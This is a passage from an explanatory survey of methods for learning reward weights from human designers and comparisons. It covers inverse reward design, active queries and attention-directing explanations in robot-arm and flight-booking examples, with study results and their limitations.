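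Averaging the sets would be a mistake. In a room without a vase, the weight on avoiding vases has no effect, so whatever value the designer left there is meaningless. Ratner and colleagues therefore judge each set by the behaviour it produces. They assume that the probability of a designer choosing certain weights is proportional to

exp(β × true reward of the resulting trajectory).

If no trajectory in the room involves a vase, the designer's choice is equally likely under every possible true weight on vases, so the algorithm learns nothing about that weight from that room.

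In one study, 30 people set weights for a grid world with five kinds of terrain. In another, 60 people set four weights for a robot arm moving near a person and a vase. On average, tuning the weights separately for each environment took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. All participants had seen the desired trajectory beforehand, whereas real designers would have to work it out themselves.

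Separate tuning did better when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain features, and about equally well when each contained two or all five. With two features the trade-off is easy anyway, and with all five each environment is as complicated as the whole problem.

Longer lists would also need enough overlap between environments. An environment with four features can show how their weights compare, which gives three independent ratios. Nineteen weights have 18, so they would need at least six overlapping environments, and more in practice because good behaviour determines each ratio only within a range. The time saving could also disappear, as Ratner and colleagues no longer found a significant one with seven or nine environments, although regret was still lower.

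In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the algorithm selects which weights its questions cover. Suppose an assistant books flights for someone who dislikes high prices, stopovers and overnight flights. The person forgot to mention overnight flights because the best training flight was a cheap, direct daytime one. The algorithm can offer two rewards that both ignore stopovers, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. The person's choice between these two inferior flights reveals the missing preference.

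With many features, such choices become difficult because some differences favour one reward and some the other. Mindermann and colleagues therefore also designed questions in which the person sets one or a few weights while the algorithm fixes the rest. The algorithm uses information gain to choose which weights the person sets and what values the others take. The fixed values need not be realistic, because they serve to create a situation in which the free weights matter.

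They tested the method on two tasks with 20 features each. When the person set one weight at a time, choosing both parts of the question worked best, but choosing only which weight to free also worked well and took less computation. However, the people were simulated, and their true weights came from a known list of a million candidates. Identifying one candidate takes 20 bits of information, while learning 20 arbitrary weights to within ε = 0.1 takes at least 63 bits.

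### How many features can a person consider?

Unlike simulated people, real people have limited working memory and may notice only some of the differences between two trajectories.

To estimate how much this could matter, suppose all features contribute equally and independently to the reward, with normally distributed differences. Suppose also that a person notices four features at random in each comparison and makes no other mistakes.

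| Features | Chance of choosing the better option |
|---|---|
| 4 | 100% |
| 8 | 75% |
| 12 | 70% |
| 19 | 65% |
| 100 | 56% |

If the four features a person notices change from question to question, the mistakes act as noise, and more answers can make up for it. But if the person always notices the same four, the algorithm will give the other features no weight. With 19 features, the cosine similarity between its estimate and the true weights could never exceed 0.46, however many questions the person answered. People probably notice the features they care about most, so the real loss of accuracy should be smaller.

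An algorithm can make comparisons easier by choosing pairs that differ in few features, but such pairs may not exist in driving and similar tasks. It can also highlight what people should look at.

### Telling people what to look at

In October 2026, Merker and colleagues combined such an explanation with their method for sorting features into well demonstrated, neglected and irrelevant ones. In one of their two simulated tasks, the robot arm carries a cup of coffee and should keep it upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and a person. The four distractors are the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker.

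The method discards the demonstrations' evidence about the neglected features and pulls the weights of the irrelevant ones towards zero. The pull is stronger when a language model labels a feature irrelevant more consistently. The prior on such a weight has a precision of c·τ, where c is the share of ten language model answers that label the feature irrelevant, and τ is the median precision of the well-demonstrated weights. If nine of the ten answers agree and τ is 100, the precision is 90, which gives the weight a standard deviation of about 0.1 around zero.

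Merker and colleagues tested all 20 cases in which the demonstrator neglected one or two of the four relevant features. Changing the prior in this way improved the reward over standard active learning by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. Changing it only for the irrelevant features helped less, so discarding misleading evidence about the neglected features accounted for much of the gain. When the method wrongly classified a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it discarded good evidence and began its questions with a worse prior.

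The explanation names the neglected features and asks the person to focus on them. The algorithm then assumes the answers depend only on these features. In a study of the coffee task, 12 people answered ten questions for each of two neglected features under four conditions (the new prior alone, the explanation alone, both, and neither).

The prior and the explanation each improved the learned reward significantly, and by about the same amount. Using both improved it by more than the two separate effects added together. The explanation also reduced the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale.

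This is good evidence that directing attention helps, but the study left out some difficulties. A simulated demonstrator provided the demonstrations, and the robot always had correct information about which feature the demonstrator had neglected. Merker and colleagues also told people the four goals, so the test did not involve their own preferences.

Participants did not significantly prefer any of the four conditions. One participant found it "definitely easier" to teach the robot after learning what it was unsure about. Another didn't know how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and a third liked balancing the features.

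That balance matters because, in simulations with one neglected feature, the explanation helped at first but the learned reward got worse as people answered more questions. Someone who looks only at the distance from the person will always pick the trajectory that stays farther away, whether that distance matters twice as much as the laptop or half as much. Each of these answers raises the weight on the distance, and the other weights shrink because the weight vector can have a length of at most 1.

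For example, suppose all four true weights are 0.5. If the weight on distance from the person grows to 0.9, the other three can be at most 0.25 each. The cosine similarity with the true weights falls to 0.83, and the robot treats this distance as more than three times as important as any other feature. The decline did not appear with two neglected features, probably because people still had to balance those two against each other. The human study stopped at ten questions per feature, which may have been too few to show a decline.

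Merker and colleagues suggest directing the person's attention to more features as the robot becomes more certain, but they have not tested when to do this, whether changing the instructions would confuse people, or how the method works with larger feature sets. If a demonstrator neglected ten features out of 19, an explanation naming all ten would hardly narrow their attention. Naming four at a time would be easier to follow, but the groups would have to overlap so that the robot could learn how weights in different groups compare. No study here in which real people gave richer answers used more than eight features.
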